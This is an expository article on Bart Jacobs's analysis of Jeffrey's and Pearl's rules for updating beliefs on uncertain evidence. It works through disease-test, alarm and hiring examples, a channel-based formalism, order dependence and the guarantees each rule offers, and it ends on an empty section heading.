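# Bart Jacobs on Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules for updating beliefs

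## Uncertain evidence and the two rules for updating on it

Updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. A doctor who gives a patient a 1% chance of having a disease and then sees a positive test should raise that probability, and Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. The rule assumes that the doctor knows what the test showed. Often people are less sure of their evidence, perhaps because the light was poor or the report came from someone who is hard of hearing. There are two established rules for such cases, one from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the other from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they can give very different answers to what looks like the same question.

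Bart Jacobs is a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. Since 2018 he has written a series of papers, some with colleagues, to clarify what each rule does and when each is appropriate. Decades after both rules had appeared in print, Jacobs and Stein (2023) wrote in *Pearl’s and Jeffrey’s Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* that the similarities and differences between the two "remain mysterious". Jacobs (2019) observed in *The Mathematics of Changing One’s Mind* that most textbooks on Bayesian probability give the subject little or no room. Yet anyone who builds software for inference or decision support has to choose a rule.

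### Hard and soft evidence

The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before taking in the evidence; the posterior is the probability that the same person gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the vertical bar means "given". The term P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The prior is P(H), and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis holds.

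Hard evidence is an observation taken as certain, such as "the test was positive". Soft evidence is an observation held with some degree of certainty, such as "I am 80% sure the test was positive". Jacobs gives the examples of an object in the dark that the observer is 70% sure is red, and an elderly neighbour with poor hearing who is 60% certain that an alarm rang. He points out that such statements can be read in two ways. The 70% may be the probability that the observer should now assign to red, with 0.3 left for all other colours. Or it may measure how strongly the glimpse supports red, which the observer must still combine with everything else they know before reaching a conclusion. Jeffrey's rule uses the first reading and Pearl's rule uses the second.

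### The disease test

Jacobs's standard example is a disease that 1% of people have. A test for it is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it.

The case of hard evidence comes first. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are sick, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 test positive as well. That makes 585 positive tests, or 5.85% of the total, which is the predicted probability of a positive result before anyone looks at the test. Bayes' rule then gives

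P(sick | positive) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0585 ≈ 15.4%

or 90 people out of 585. The other 9,415 people test negative, and only 10 of them are sick, so P(sick | negative) is about 0.1%. A positive result raises the probability of disease fifteenfold and still leaves it low, because the disease is rare and most positive tests come from the large healthy group.

Now suppose that someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure that it was positive. To apply Jeffrey's rule, one takes the two posteriors just computed and averages them, with the certainties as weights:

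0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1% ≈ 12.3%

Pearl's method starts from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables that depend on one another and each variable has a table of conditional probabilities. Here the network has one arrow, from "disease" to "test". One adds a third node, "certainty", with an arrow running to it from "test". Its table gives the node a probability of 0.8 of being on if the test is positive and 0.2 if the test is negative. One then treats the new node as hard evidence, as if one had observed it to be on, and lets Bayes' rule do the rest. A sick person can switch the node on by way of a positive test or a negative one, with a total probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For a healthy person the total is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. So

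P(sick | certainty) = 0.01 × 0.74 / (0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99 × 0.23) ≈ 3.1%

The two answers, 12% and 3%, differ by a factor of four, though both start from the same prior, the same test and the same "80% sure".

The gap arises because the two calculations use the 80% differently. Pearl's calculation fits an observer who misreads one result in five, whether it is positive or negative. Given all 10,000 tests, this observer would correctly report 468 of the 585 positives but would also report 1,883 of the 9,415 negatives as positive. Only 468 of these 2,351 positive reports, about 20%, are right. Of the 2,351 people reported as positive, 74 are sick, which gives the 3.1%. An observer who reasons in Pearl's way therefore ends up only 20% sure that the test was positive, because positive tests are so rare that most reports of them are mistakes. In Jeffrey's calculation, the 80% is how sure the observer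 is after taking the rarity of positive tests into account.

*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) likewise says that Jeffrey's rule concerns uncertainty about an observation given some further evidence, whereas Pearl's needs the likelihood of that evidence given the observation. In the example, Jeffrey's 80% is the probability of a positive test given the glimpse, while Pearl's is the probability of such a glimpse given a positive test. Confusing the two is an old error in reasoning about probabilities, and the phrase "80% sure" makes that error easy.

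### Where the rules agree and where they part

With r as the observer's certainty that the test was positive, the two calculations give these probabilities of disease:

| Certainty of a positive test | Jeffrey's rule | Pearl's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 5.85% | 1.00% | 0.16% |
| 30% | 4.69% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 7.75% | 1.00% |
| 80% | 12.33% | 3.15% |
| 95% | 14.62% | 8.38% |
| 100% | 15.38% | 15.38% |

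When r is 0 or 1, the evidence is hard and both rules reduce to Bayes' rule. Between those values, Jeffrey's posterior follows a straight line, because it is r times one fixed number plus (1 − r) times another. Pearl's posterior follows a curve that stays low for most values of r and climbs steeply as r approaches 1. Under Pearl's rule, even an observer who is 95% sure that the test was positive gets little more than half of the full effect of a positive test.

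Under each rule, there is a level of certainty in a positive test at which the evidence changes nothing. For Jeffrey's rule it is 5.85%, the predicted probability of a positive test. If someone looks at the test and is 5.85% sure that it was positive, averaging the two posteriors with weights of 5.85% and 94.15% gives back the prior of 1%. For Pearl's rule it is 50%, because the certainty node is then as likely to be on after a negative test as after a positive one, and so carries no information. Jacobs says informally that you learn nothing from what you already know under Jeffrey's rule, and nothing from no information under Pearl's. He finds both principles sensible.

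The two rules move the probability of disease in opposite directions when an observer's confidence that the test was positive is between 5.85% and 50%. At 30% confidence, for example, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of a positive test from under 6% to 30%, which raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 4.7%. Under Pearl's rule, 30% confidence means that the glimpse was more than twice as likely to occur with a negative test as with a positive one (0.7 against 0.3), so the probability of disease falls to about 0.5%.

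Both rules take account of the prior, which people often neglect when interpreting medical tests. Jacobs shows this by repeating the exercise with a disease that 10% of people have. At 80% certainty, Jeffrey's rule then gives about 54% and Pearl's about 26%, both far above their earlier values. The gap also narrows from a factor of four to a factor of two, because a positive test is now less surprising, with a predicted probability of 13.5%. If the predicted probability were exactly 50%, the rules would agree at every level of certainty, because the strength of the evidence would then equal the resulting belief that the test is positive.

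### Where the rules come from

Jeffrey (1926–2002) set out his rule in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, in a chapter called "Probability Kinematics". His stock example was looking at something by candlelight. He was arguing against the view that a rational person changes a belief only by becoming certain of some piece of evidence and applying Bayes' rule to it. In his 1983 essay *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he asked what that piece of evidence is supposed to be. "The senses are not telegraph lines", he wrote, on which the world sends us sentences to reason from.

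One of Jeffrey's cases, taken from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, is a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and think the two about equally likely. Then you hear the voice and become 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound caused the change, but hardly anyone could describe it in a sentence on which to update in the usual way, or would recognise such a sentence if someone else produced it. Jeffrey granted that people are tempted to think the sentence must exist, but he saw nothing irrational in being unable to produce or recognise it. We recognise friends' faces and handwriting in the same way. In a later text, the chapter *Decision*, he added that he and his wife had gradually become sure that a man shaking their hands on Broadway was Mayor Dinkins of New York, though they had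 no hope of formulating the sensory data that had persuaded them.

Jeffrey's rule lets such an experience directly change the probabilities of a few propositions (Olivier or Gielgud, positive or negative), then uses the weighted average to update everything else. The rule requires what Jeffrey called rigidity, which means that the experience must not change the conditional probabilities. Hearing the voice may change your mind about who is reading, but it must not change how likely you think it is that the reader loved Vivien Leigh if the reader is Gielgud. In the disease test, the glimpse must leave the probability of disease given a positive result at 15.4%. If the observer also noticed that the patient looked ill, the condition would fail and the average of 12.3% would no longer be the right answer. Jeffrey insisted that the formula follows from the ordinary laws of probability when rigidity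 holds and has no justification otherwise.

Pearl came to the problem from artificial intelligence, where he was developing Bayesian networks to help machines reason under uncertainty. His 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, has separate sections on "Virtual (Intangible) Evidence" and Jeffrey's rule. Pearl accepts Jeffrey's point that nobody can put the experience into words, but he keeps Bayes' rule. He treats the experience as an ordinary observation, certain but undescribed, and states only how much more likely it would be under one possibility than under another. For the glimpse in the dark, that likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one. The extra node in the network stands for the undescribed observation.

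In a 1990 paper, Pearl turned this into a criticism of Jeffrey's rule. He argued that whether rigidity holds depends on which of a person's beliefs bear on one another directly and which do so only through other beliefs. Applying the rule while ignoring this structure can lead to absurd conclusions. But a person who knows the structure can build the network and use Bayes' rule, so it is unclear why anyone would need Jeffrey's. The argument has force for a designer who can specify the whole network, but less for Jeffrey's listener, who knows how sure the voice has made them and may have no idea of the likelihood ratio that produced that confidence.

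A later paper by Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl, *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996), is more conciliatory and matches each rule to a kind of report. An "all things considered" report gives the final degree of belief, which already includes the prior and all earlier evidence, and Jeffrey's rule applies to it. A "nothing else considered" report gives only the support that the new evidence provides on its own, and Pearl's rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. In the disease test, the prior odds of a positive result are 585 to 9,415. Multiplying them by four gives about one to four, which is the 20% that Pearl's observer reached above. Goldszmidt and Pearl still saw a practical drawback in Jeffrey's rule. With several uncertain reports at once, someone has to supply a final probability for every combination of them, which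 is a "hopeless computation" when there are many reports.

The distinction between the kinds of report also underlies the comparison that later authors cite most. In *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) aimed to analyse and unify the two methods. In the longer 2005 version, they said the methods differ in how they specify uncertain evidence. Jeffrey's method specifies the evidence by its effect on one's beliefs once accepted, which depends on the prior as well as the evidence, while Pearl's specifies only the evidence's strength. They also showed how to translate between the two. To end up 80% sure of a positive test that had a predicted probability of 5.85%, an observer needs a glimpse about 64 times as likely with a positive result as with a negative one. Pearl's calculation yields Jeffrey's 12.3% if it uses 64 to one instead of four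 to one.

On this account, the rules never really disagree, and the conflict over the disease test comes from using the same number in both when each requires a different one. Jacobs accepts the translations but doubts that the account works in general. He prefers to describe the rules by what they do with the evidence, with Jeffrey's correcting a belief and Pearl's improving it.

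## Both rules written in terms of channels

Jacobs bases his doubt about Chan and Darwiche's account on mathematics from his 2019 article. He modeled that mathematics on the theory of programming languages, where one can describe a program by how it carries a starting state forward to a result, or by how it carries a condition on the result back to a condition on the start. Probabilities can be carried in both directions too. In Jacobs's version, Pearl's rule carries a condition backward through a channel, while Jeffrey's rule reverses the channel and carries a distribution through it.

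### Distributions, predicates and channels

A distribution gives each possibility a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. In the disease test, the prior, written ω, is a distribution that gives 0.01 to "sick" and 0.99 to "healthy". A predicate also gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers need not add up to one, because each measures separately how well that possibility fits the evidence. The pair "0.8 for positive, 0.2 for negative" can be either a distribution or a predicate, which gives the two readings of "80% sure". The pair 0.4 and 0.1 can only be a predicate, because it adds up to 0.5.

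The validity of a predicate p in a distribution ω is its expected value:

ω ⊨ p = Σ ω(x) × p(x)

where the sum runs over all possibilities x. If p takes only the values 0 and 1, it picks out an event, and its validity is the ordinary probability of that event. To condition ω on p, one multiplies each probability by the value of the predicate and divides by the validity, so that the results add up to one again:

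ω|p (x) = ω(x) × p(x) / (ω ⊨ p)

This is Bayes' rule with the predicate in the place of the likelihood.

A channel is a function from each hidden possibility to a distribution over observations. The test channel, s, sends "sick" to 0.9 positive and 0.1 negative, and "healthy" to 0.05 positive and 0.95 negative. It holds the same information as the table for the arrow from "disease" to "test" in Pearl's network. A distribution over hidden possibilities moves forward along the channel and becomes a prediction:

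(s ≫ ω)(y) = Σ ω(x) × s(x)(y)

For the disease test this gives 5.85% positive and 94.15% negative. A predicate q on observations moves the other way and becomes a predicate on hidden possibilities:

(s ≪ q)(x) = Σ s(x)(y) × q(y)

The new predicate gives the average value of q over the test results, for a sick person and for a healthy person. If q is 0.8 for a positive test and 0.2 for a negative one, these averages are the 0.74 and 0.23 from Pearl's calculation. The new predicate has the same validity in the prior as q has in the prediction. In this example, the validity of q is 0.0585 × 0.8 + 0.9415 × 0.2 = 0.2351, and the validity of the new predicate is 0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99 × 0.23 = 0.2351.

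The last part is the reversed channel, which runs from observations to hidden possibilities. For each observation y it gives the posterior that Bayes' rule yields after a certain observation of y:

s†(y)(x) = ω(x) × s(x)(y) / (s ≫ ω)(y)

In this example, the reversed channel sends "positive" to a 15.4% probability of being sick and "negative" to 0.1%. The channel s describes only the test, but its reversal also depends on the prior, so the same test has a different reversed channel in a population where the disease is more common. The formula also requires every observation to have a predicted probability above zero. Jacobs warns that for continuous quantities a reversed channel may not exist or may not be unique, whereas conditioning on a predicate still works.

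### The two definitions

Pearl's rule takes a prior ω, a channel s and a predicate q on observations. The Pearl update is the prior conditioned on the carried-back predicate:

ω|(s ≪ q)

In the disease test that is 0.01 × 0.74 / 0.2351, or 3.1%. This calculation doesn't need the extra "certainty" node. The node's table had one number between 0 and 1 for each test result, which is already a predicate, so adding the node and observing it to be on is the same as conditioning on that predicate.

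Jeffrey's rule takes a distribution ρ over observations instead. The Jeffrey update sends it through the reversed channel:

s† ≫ ρ

With ρ at 80% positive and 20% negative, this is the weighted average of the two posteriors, 12.3%. Jacobs presents this formula as the article's main new observation, since the description of Pearl's rule was already known. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) applies both definitions to collections of observations.

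The definitions also show why Chan and Darwiche's translations between the rules work. To turn a Pearl update into a Jeffrey update, one conditions the prediction on the predicate, which gives the 20% that Pearl's observer reached, and sends the result through the reversed channel. In the other direction, one divides the evidence by the prediction, which gives 0.8 / 0.0585 ≈ 13.7 for a positive test and 0.2 / 0.9415 ≈ 0.21 for a negative one. Dividing the first value by the second gives the ratio of 64 to one.

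Both translations use the prediction, so they depend on the prior. If 10% of people had the disease, an observer would need a ratio of only about 26 to one to become 80% sure that the test was positive. A software designer therefore cannot use a fixed table to convert one kind of input into the other.

### Whether the order of the evidence matters

Under Pearl's rule, two pieces of evidence give the same posterior in either order, because each update only multiplies the prior probabilities by some numbers and rescales the result. The rescaling cancels any common factor, so a certainty of 50% has no effect, and a predicate with values 0.8 and 0.2 has the same effect as one with values 0.4 and 0.1.

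A Jeffrey update has no effect when the evidence equals the prediction. Jeffrey updates do not commute in general, because the reversed channel depends on the prior and has to be recalculated after each update.

Suppose that a doctor gives one patient two separate tests and reads both results in the dark, with 80% certainty of a positive result for one and 30% for the other. The probability of disease then moves as follows:

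| Order of the readings | Pearl's rule | Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, then 30% | 1% → 3.1% → 1.6% | 1% → 12.3% → 22.5% |
| 30%, then 80% | 1% → 0.5% → 1.6% | 1% → 4.7% → 37.7% |

Some philosophers have criticized Jeffrey's rule because its result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Two doctors who have seen the same two tests have the same information, so it seems irrational for them to disagree because they saw the results in different orders. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, illustrate the intuition with newspaper columns about an election, where you end up having read the same columns whichever one you read first.

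Koops (2022), in *Learning from soft evidence*, gives an extreme case in which witnesses report the colour of a speeding car. There is no test between the colour and the report, so a Jeffrey update replaces the current probability with the witness's figure. If one witness is 70% sure that the car was red and the next is 20% sure, the final probability is 20%, and in the opposite order it is 70%. Koops points out that this is reasonable only if the later witness has already taken the earlier testimony into account.

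The standard reply to the objection starts from the same point, that a final probability reflects all of a person's evidence, old and new. Two people can therefore reach the same figure by learning different things. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces this point to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who raised it in correspondence with Jeffrey in the late 1950s. In the table, when the 30% reading comes first, it raises the probability of a positive result from 5.9%, which multiplies the odds by 6.9. After the 80% reading, the predicted probability for the other test is already 15.5%, so moving to 30% multiplies the odds by only 2.3. The doctors in the two rows have learned different things, so they need not agree.

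In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that the input is the strength of the new evidence alone, which one can express as the ratio of new odds to old odds. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argued that learning the same thing means having the same ratios, and that the worry about order had been unjustified. The final probabilities agree if each piece of evidence has the same ratio in both orders and, apart from special cases, only if it does. With ratios of 64.4 for one test and 6.9 for the other, the probability of disease is about 41% whichever test the doctor reads first.

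Field took his number to be the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeated exposure to the same stimulus would then drive the probability towards certainty, so someone could become sure of a test result just by glancing at it repeatedly in the same bad light. Wagner thinks this objection led philosophers to overlook a good piece of mathematics, which does not depend on Field's reading of the number. Without that reading, a repeated glance that adds no information can have a ratio of one.

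The reply works, but it gives Jeffrey's rule the kind of input that Pearl's rule uses. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that Field's formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with Field's ratio supplying the likelihoods, as in Pearl's method. They also ask how you should combine your own probability with that of an equally well-informed columnist before using Jeffrey's rule to adjust your other beliefs. If you give a candidate 40% and the columnist gives 80%, averaging gives 60%, but then the result can depend on the order in which you read the columns. Under mild conditions (for instance, that two people who are both at 50% stay there), the only method that always makes the order irrelevant is to multiply the probabilities and rescale, which gives 73%. In Jacobs's terms, this method conditions on the columnist's opinion as a predicate.

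So order dependence does not make Jeffrey's rule irrational for a person whose figures are final beliefs, but it can cause errors when someone collects figures from independent sources and applies the rule to them one after another.

### Correction and improvement

Jacobs calls Jeffrey's rule correction and Pearl's rule improvement, labels that reflect what each does with the prediction. In a Jeffrey update, the distribution ρ replaces the prediction, and the reversed channel turns ρ into an updated distribution over the hidden possibilities. The doctor predicted 5.85% positive, finds 80%, and adjusts to the new situation. Jacobs locates the "surprise" in this replacement. In a Pearl update, the evidence is a predicate that combines with the prior without replacing anything. Jacobs speaks of improvement because the predicate has a higher validity after the update than before.

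A designer sometimes wants a new belief to replace an old one. Jacobs cites a system by Marco Valtorta and colleagues in which several agents each have their own Bayesian network. When one agent communicates its belief about a shared variable, the receiving agent must replace its own belief about that variable with the sender's, which is what Jeffrey's rule does.

For most cases Jacobs gives less definite advice, which he admits "remains vague". He offers it to start a discussion, not as a procedure for finding the right rule. He also suggests a mixture, s times the Jeffrey posterior plus (1 − s) times the Pearl posterior, where s represents the novelty of the evidence. But he gives no way to measure novelty, so the mixture only replaces the problem of choosing a rule with that of choosing s.

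An example from David Barber's textbook *Bayesian Reasoning and Machine Learning* shows the difficulty. A house has a 1% chance of a burglary and a one-in-a-million chance of an earthquake. The alarm almost always rings if either occurs and has a 0.01% chance of ringing if neither does. "Imagine that we are 70% sure we heard the alarm sounding." The probability of a burglary is then 69% by Jeffrey's rule and 2% by Pearl's.

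Barber uses Jeffrey's rule. Jacobs finds Pearl's more natural because, he says, there is no surprise to correct. (His printed sentence swaps "former" and "latter", but his reason fits only Pearl's rule.) Barber's choice seems easier to defend. Before anyone hears anything, the alarm has about a 1% chance of ringing, so being 70% sure that it rang is a large departure from the prediction. Under Pearl's rule, the listener ends up only 2.3% sure that the alarm rang, which is hard to reconcile with the question's wording. Pearl's answer would suit a different report, such as "the noise I heard was a bit more than twice as likely with the alarm ringing as without it".

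A case from Dietrich, List and Bradley (2016), in *Belief revision generalized*, combines a correction with ordinary learning. Ann must decide whether to hire Bob, and she starts with these probabilities:

| | Experienced | Not experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Not competent | 0.1 | 0.4 |

She thus gives Bob a 50% chance of being competent, and would raise it to 80% if she learned only that he had experience. She opens his letter to find out. Before she reaches the part about experience, she notices that his written English is poor and lowers the probability of competence to 12.5%. Dietrich and colleagues treat this as a Jeffrey update, because Ann had not foreseen this kind of evidence. They say that a Bayesian model of similar cases involves "a heavy dose of fiction", since it has to give people prior probabilities for things they never thought about.

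The Jeffrey update keeps the proportions within each row of the table. Competence now has probability 12.5%, divided four to one between experienced and not experienced, and the remaining 87.5% is divided one to four. Ann then reads that Bob has experience. Conditioning on this raises the probability of competence from 12.5% to 4/11, or about 36%, which is still below the 50% she started with.

Jacobs describes the step about experience as Pearl's rule and the step about Bob's English as Jeffrey's. The labels fit his reading, but the example does not show a difference between the rules, because the statement about experience is hard evidence and both rules treat hard evidence alike. The order of the steps also need not matter. Ann's odds of competence fell by a factor of seven because of the poor English. If she had learned of the experience first and then divided the odds by seven, she would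 also have reached 36%. She would have ended at 12.5% only if she had insisted on "one in eight" as her final figure regardless of what else she knew.

### When the evidence becomes the new prediction

Chan and Darwiche hold that Jeffrey's evidence describes what one believes after accepting it. If so, an observer who updates on "80% positive" should afterwards assign a probability of 80% to a positive result. Jacobs replies that this is guaranteed only for deterministic channels, in which each hidden possibility always produces the same observation.

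Jacobs takes an example from Joseph Halpern's textbook *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. An object is red, blue or green with probability 20% each, or yellow with probability 40%. After a glimpse in a dim room, an observer gives 70% to "green or blue" and 30% to "red or yellow". The channel is deterministic because it assigns each colour to exactly one of these two groups. Jeffrey's rule gives 35% each to green and blue, 10% to red and 20% to yellow, so "green or blue" has exactly 70%. Pearl's rule, with the same numbers, gives "green or blue" 61%. Jacobs also shows that, for deterministic channels, no distribution that agrees with the evidence is closer to the prior than the Jeffrey update, where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

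Most early examples of Jeffrey's rule were of this kind, and Jacobs thinks this explains how the idea of specifying evidence by its effect arose. Dietrich and colleagues make agreement with the evidence an axiom. They also require that an update leave unchanged any conditional probability about which the evidence gives no information. They derive Jeffrey's rule for evidence about groups of possibilities from these two requirements.

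The disease test is not deterministic, since a sick person can test negative. After the Jeffrey update the probability of disease is 12.3%, and sending this forward through the test channel predicts a positive test with probability 0.123 × 0.9 + 0.877 × 0.05, or 15.5%. This is up from 5.9% but still far below 80%. Even a certain positive result would raise the prediction only to 18%. To predict 80% positive, a doctor would have to be 88% sure that the patient was sick, far more than any single test result could justify.

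Chan and Darwiche's account has a good answer to this, however. The 15.5% is the probability that a new test of the same patient would be positive, and the observer can still be 80% sure that the test already taken was positive. In terms of channels, the possibilities become pairs of a health state and a test result, just as Ann's table pairs competence with experience. The channel from each pair to its test result is deterministic, so Jeffrey's rule gives a positive result a probability of exactly 80%, and it still gives disease 12.3%. Specifying evidence by its effect therefore works for the observation itself. It fails if "effect" means what the updated prior predicts for the next observation, because a single Jeffrey update moves that prediction only part of the way to the specified probability.

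## What each rule guarantees, and how to use several observations

A Jeffrey update moves the prediction only part of the way towards the evidence, but by one standard measure it never moves the prediction further away. Jacobs (2021) proved this in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, and also proved that a Pearl update never lowers the validity of the evidence. These theorems give a precise meaning to the labels "correction" for Jeffrey's rule and "improvement" for Pearl's. In later papers Jacobs applied both rules to several observations at once, where the choice between them depends on whether the observations concern one case or many.

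### Pearl's rule raises validity

In the disease test, the evidence "80% sure of a positive result" has a validity of 0.2351 in the prior. After the Pearl update, which raises the probability of disease to 3.15%, the validity of the same evidence is

0.0315 × 0.74 + 0.9685 × 0.23 ≈ 0.246

The proof that validity never falls takes only a few lines. A Pearl update multiplies each probability by the value of the predicate. Possibilities that fit the evidence better than average therefore gain probability, those that fit it worse lose some, and the average fit rises. The size of the rise is the variance of the predicate divided by its validity in the prior:

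(ω|p ⊨ p) − (ω ⊨ p) = Var(p) / (ω ⊨ p)

Here the variance is about 0.0026, and dividing it by 0.2351 gives the rise of 0.011. A variance is never negative, so the validity cannot fall. It stays the same only if every possibility fits the evidence equally well, as happens when the observer is 50% sure of a positive test.

### Jeffrey's rule lowers divergence

The theorem about Jeffrey's rule measures error by KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions τ and ρ over the same observations, it is

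D(τ, ρ) = Σ τ(y) × ln(τ(y) / ρ(y))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not an ordinary distance, because swapping the distributions usually changes the result.

In the theorem, τ is the evidence and ρ is the prediction. The evidence in the disease test is 80% positive, and the prior predicts 5.85%, so the divergence is

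0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.0585) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9415) ≈ 1.78

(With the distributions swapped, it would be 1.31.) After the Jeffrey update the prediction is 15.48% positive, and the divergence has fallen to

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1548) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8452) ≈ 1.03

Jacobs needed heavy machinery to prove that this always happens. He called one of the theorems he relied on a "mathematical bazooka" and left open whether there was an easier way. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, found one by putting together known facts about expectation maximisation, a method for estimating hidden quantities. They split the fall in divergence into two parts:

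- One part is the divergence between the updated distribution over hidden possibilities and the prior.
- The other part compares two posteriors for each observation, one that Bayes' rule gives from the old prior and one that it gives from the updated distribution. It is the average divergence between them, weighted by the evidence.

Both parts are divergences or averages of divergences, so neither can be negative. In the disease test they are 0.203 and 0.554, which add up to the fall of 0.757.

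The result depends on the measure of error. Jacobs reports a case in which both rules move the prediction slightly further from the evidence when error is measured instead by the largest difference in the probability of any event.

### Why the guarantees do not settle the choice

Other theorists now introduce the two rules by these guarantees, as in *Partial Markov Categories* (2025). But the guarantees don't help much in choosing between the rules. The table shows how each rule affects validity and divergence in the disease test. The same pair of numbers is used as a predicate for validity and as a distribution for divergence.

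| | Validity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| **80% sure of a positive test** | | |
| Before updating | 0.235 | 1.78 |
| After Pearl's rule | 0.246 | 1.57 |
| After Jeffrey's rule | 0.293 | 1.03 |
| **30% sure of a positive test** | | |
| Before updating | 0.677 | 0.283 |
| After Pearl's rule | 0.678 | 0.302 |
| After Jeffrey's rule | 0.664 | 0.178 |

At 30%, each rule improves its own measure and worsens the other. Jacobs makes the same point with an artificial example. At 80%, however, Jeffrey's rule does better on both measures, including validity, which Pearl's rule is supposed to improve. The theorems guarantee only that each rule will not worsen its own measure, so another update may improve that measure more.

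A better score also isn't always a reason to believe something. The doctor would get the highest validity, 0.74, by declaring the patient sick. Setting the probability of disease to 88% would reduce the divergence to zero, because the doctor would then predict a positive test with 80% probability. But one blurry reading doesn't justify either conclusion.

Repeating the Jeffrey update with the same evidence moves the probability of disease from 1% to 12%, 58%, 79% and 85%, and then slowly towards that 88%. *Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map* (2026), a paper on quantum information, proves that repeated Jeffrey updates bring the divergence down to its smallest possible value. Repeating the update for a single patient would be a mistake, since it counts one observation many times. But suppose that 80% of a large group test positive and nobody knows how common the disease is in that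 group. If the test works as described, about 88% of the group must be sick, and the initial 1% was a bad guess.

Pinzón and Palamidessi address this second kind of problem. They assume that each observation comes from a separate hidden case, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and they aim to estimate that distribution. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) makes a related point about experiments on a molecule. Repeated updating makes sense for beliefs about a source that produces many copies of the molecule, but not for beliefs about one particular molecule that can yield no new evidence.

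### One patient or several

Jacobs and Stein had already proposed in 2023 that the rules differ in whether one wants to learn about an individual or a population. Jacobs made this the centre of his account in 2024, when he redefined evidence as a collection of observations. Instead of "two-thirds positive", the evidence is now two positive tests and one negative test, each of them certain. Both rules apply Bayes' rule to the separate results, but they combine them differently:

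- **Pearl's rule** treats the results as facts about one case. It conditions the prior on the first result, then conditions the outcome on the second, and so on.
- **Jeffrey's rule** treats them as independent draws. It conditions the original prior on each result separately and averages the posteriors.

Jacobs's example is a disease that 5% of people have. The test is positive for 90% of sick people and 40% of healthy people. Two tests come out positive and one negative. The problem is to find how likely these results were and how likely the disease is now.

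On Jeffrey's reading, each test is done on a new person from the population. The chance of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.425 every time. The negative result can come first, second or third, so the likelihood of the evidence is

3 × 0.425 × 0.425 × 0.575 ≈ 0.3116

On Pearl's reading, all three tests are done on the same person. The chance of two positives and a negative in a given order is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if that person is sick and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if not. The likelihood is

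3 × (0.05 × 0.081 + 0.95 × 0.096) ≈ 0.2858

The two likelihoods can be much further apart. Another of Jacobs's examples fits a condition that 40% of people have and a test that is positive for 98% of those with it and 1% of those without it. One positive and one negative result have a likelihood of 0.479 if they come from two people, but only 0.028 if they come from one, because a test this accurate rarely gives the same person two different results.

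The two rules also give different posteriors for the same three results. A single positive test raises the probability of disease from 5% to 10.6%, and a single negative test lowers it to 0.9%. Jeffrey's rule averages these, with weights of two-thirds and one-third, and gives 7.3%, which is above the initial 5%. Pearl's rule gives 0.05 × 0.081 / (0.05 × 0.081 + 0.95 × 0.096), or 4.3%, which is below it.

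The two rules differ most when observations contradict each other. If one observation proves that the patient is sick and another proves that the patient is healthy, Pearl's rule gives no answer, because no possibility fits both. Jeffrey's rule gives a 50% probability of sickness. That is sensible if the observations concern two different people, but if they concern the same person, one of them must be wrong.

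### Counted results and soft evidence

Conditioning on two positives and a negative gives a different result from a Pearl update on a single soft observation with strengths of two-thirds and one-third. Jacobs and Stein compare the two for a better test, which is positive for only 5% of healthy people. With a prior of 5%, conditioning on three separate results from one patient gives a 64% probability of disease. For the single soft observation, Pearl's rule gives 9% and Jeffrey's rule gives 33%.

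To explain the gap between 9% and 33%, they describe a nightclub whose managers want 75% of the people inside to be rock fans and the rest to be pop fans. The doorman has a device that displays "rock" three times out of four and "pop" otherwise, and he admits the next person in the queue only if that person's taste matches the display. If the display changes only after someone gets in, 75% of those admitted are rock fans, whatever the mix in the queue. This is how Jeffrey's rule works. If the display changes after every person, admitted or not, the mix inside also depends on the queue. For example, if 20% of the people in the queue are rock fans, 43% of those admitted will be. This is how Pearl's rule for soft evidence works, and here it triples the odds that a person is a rock fan.

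Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025), in *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, attribute the difference between the rules to when each one rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Pearl's rule combines everything and then rescales, while Jeffrey's rescales separately for each possible test result before averaging. In the paper's example, a third of people have the disease, and an unclear reading means "positive" 75% of the time. The probability of disease is then 38.5% under Pearl's rule and 37.1% under Jeffrey's. The paper describes the two calculations as "arguably answering two different questions".

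### Mixing the rules

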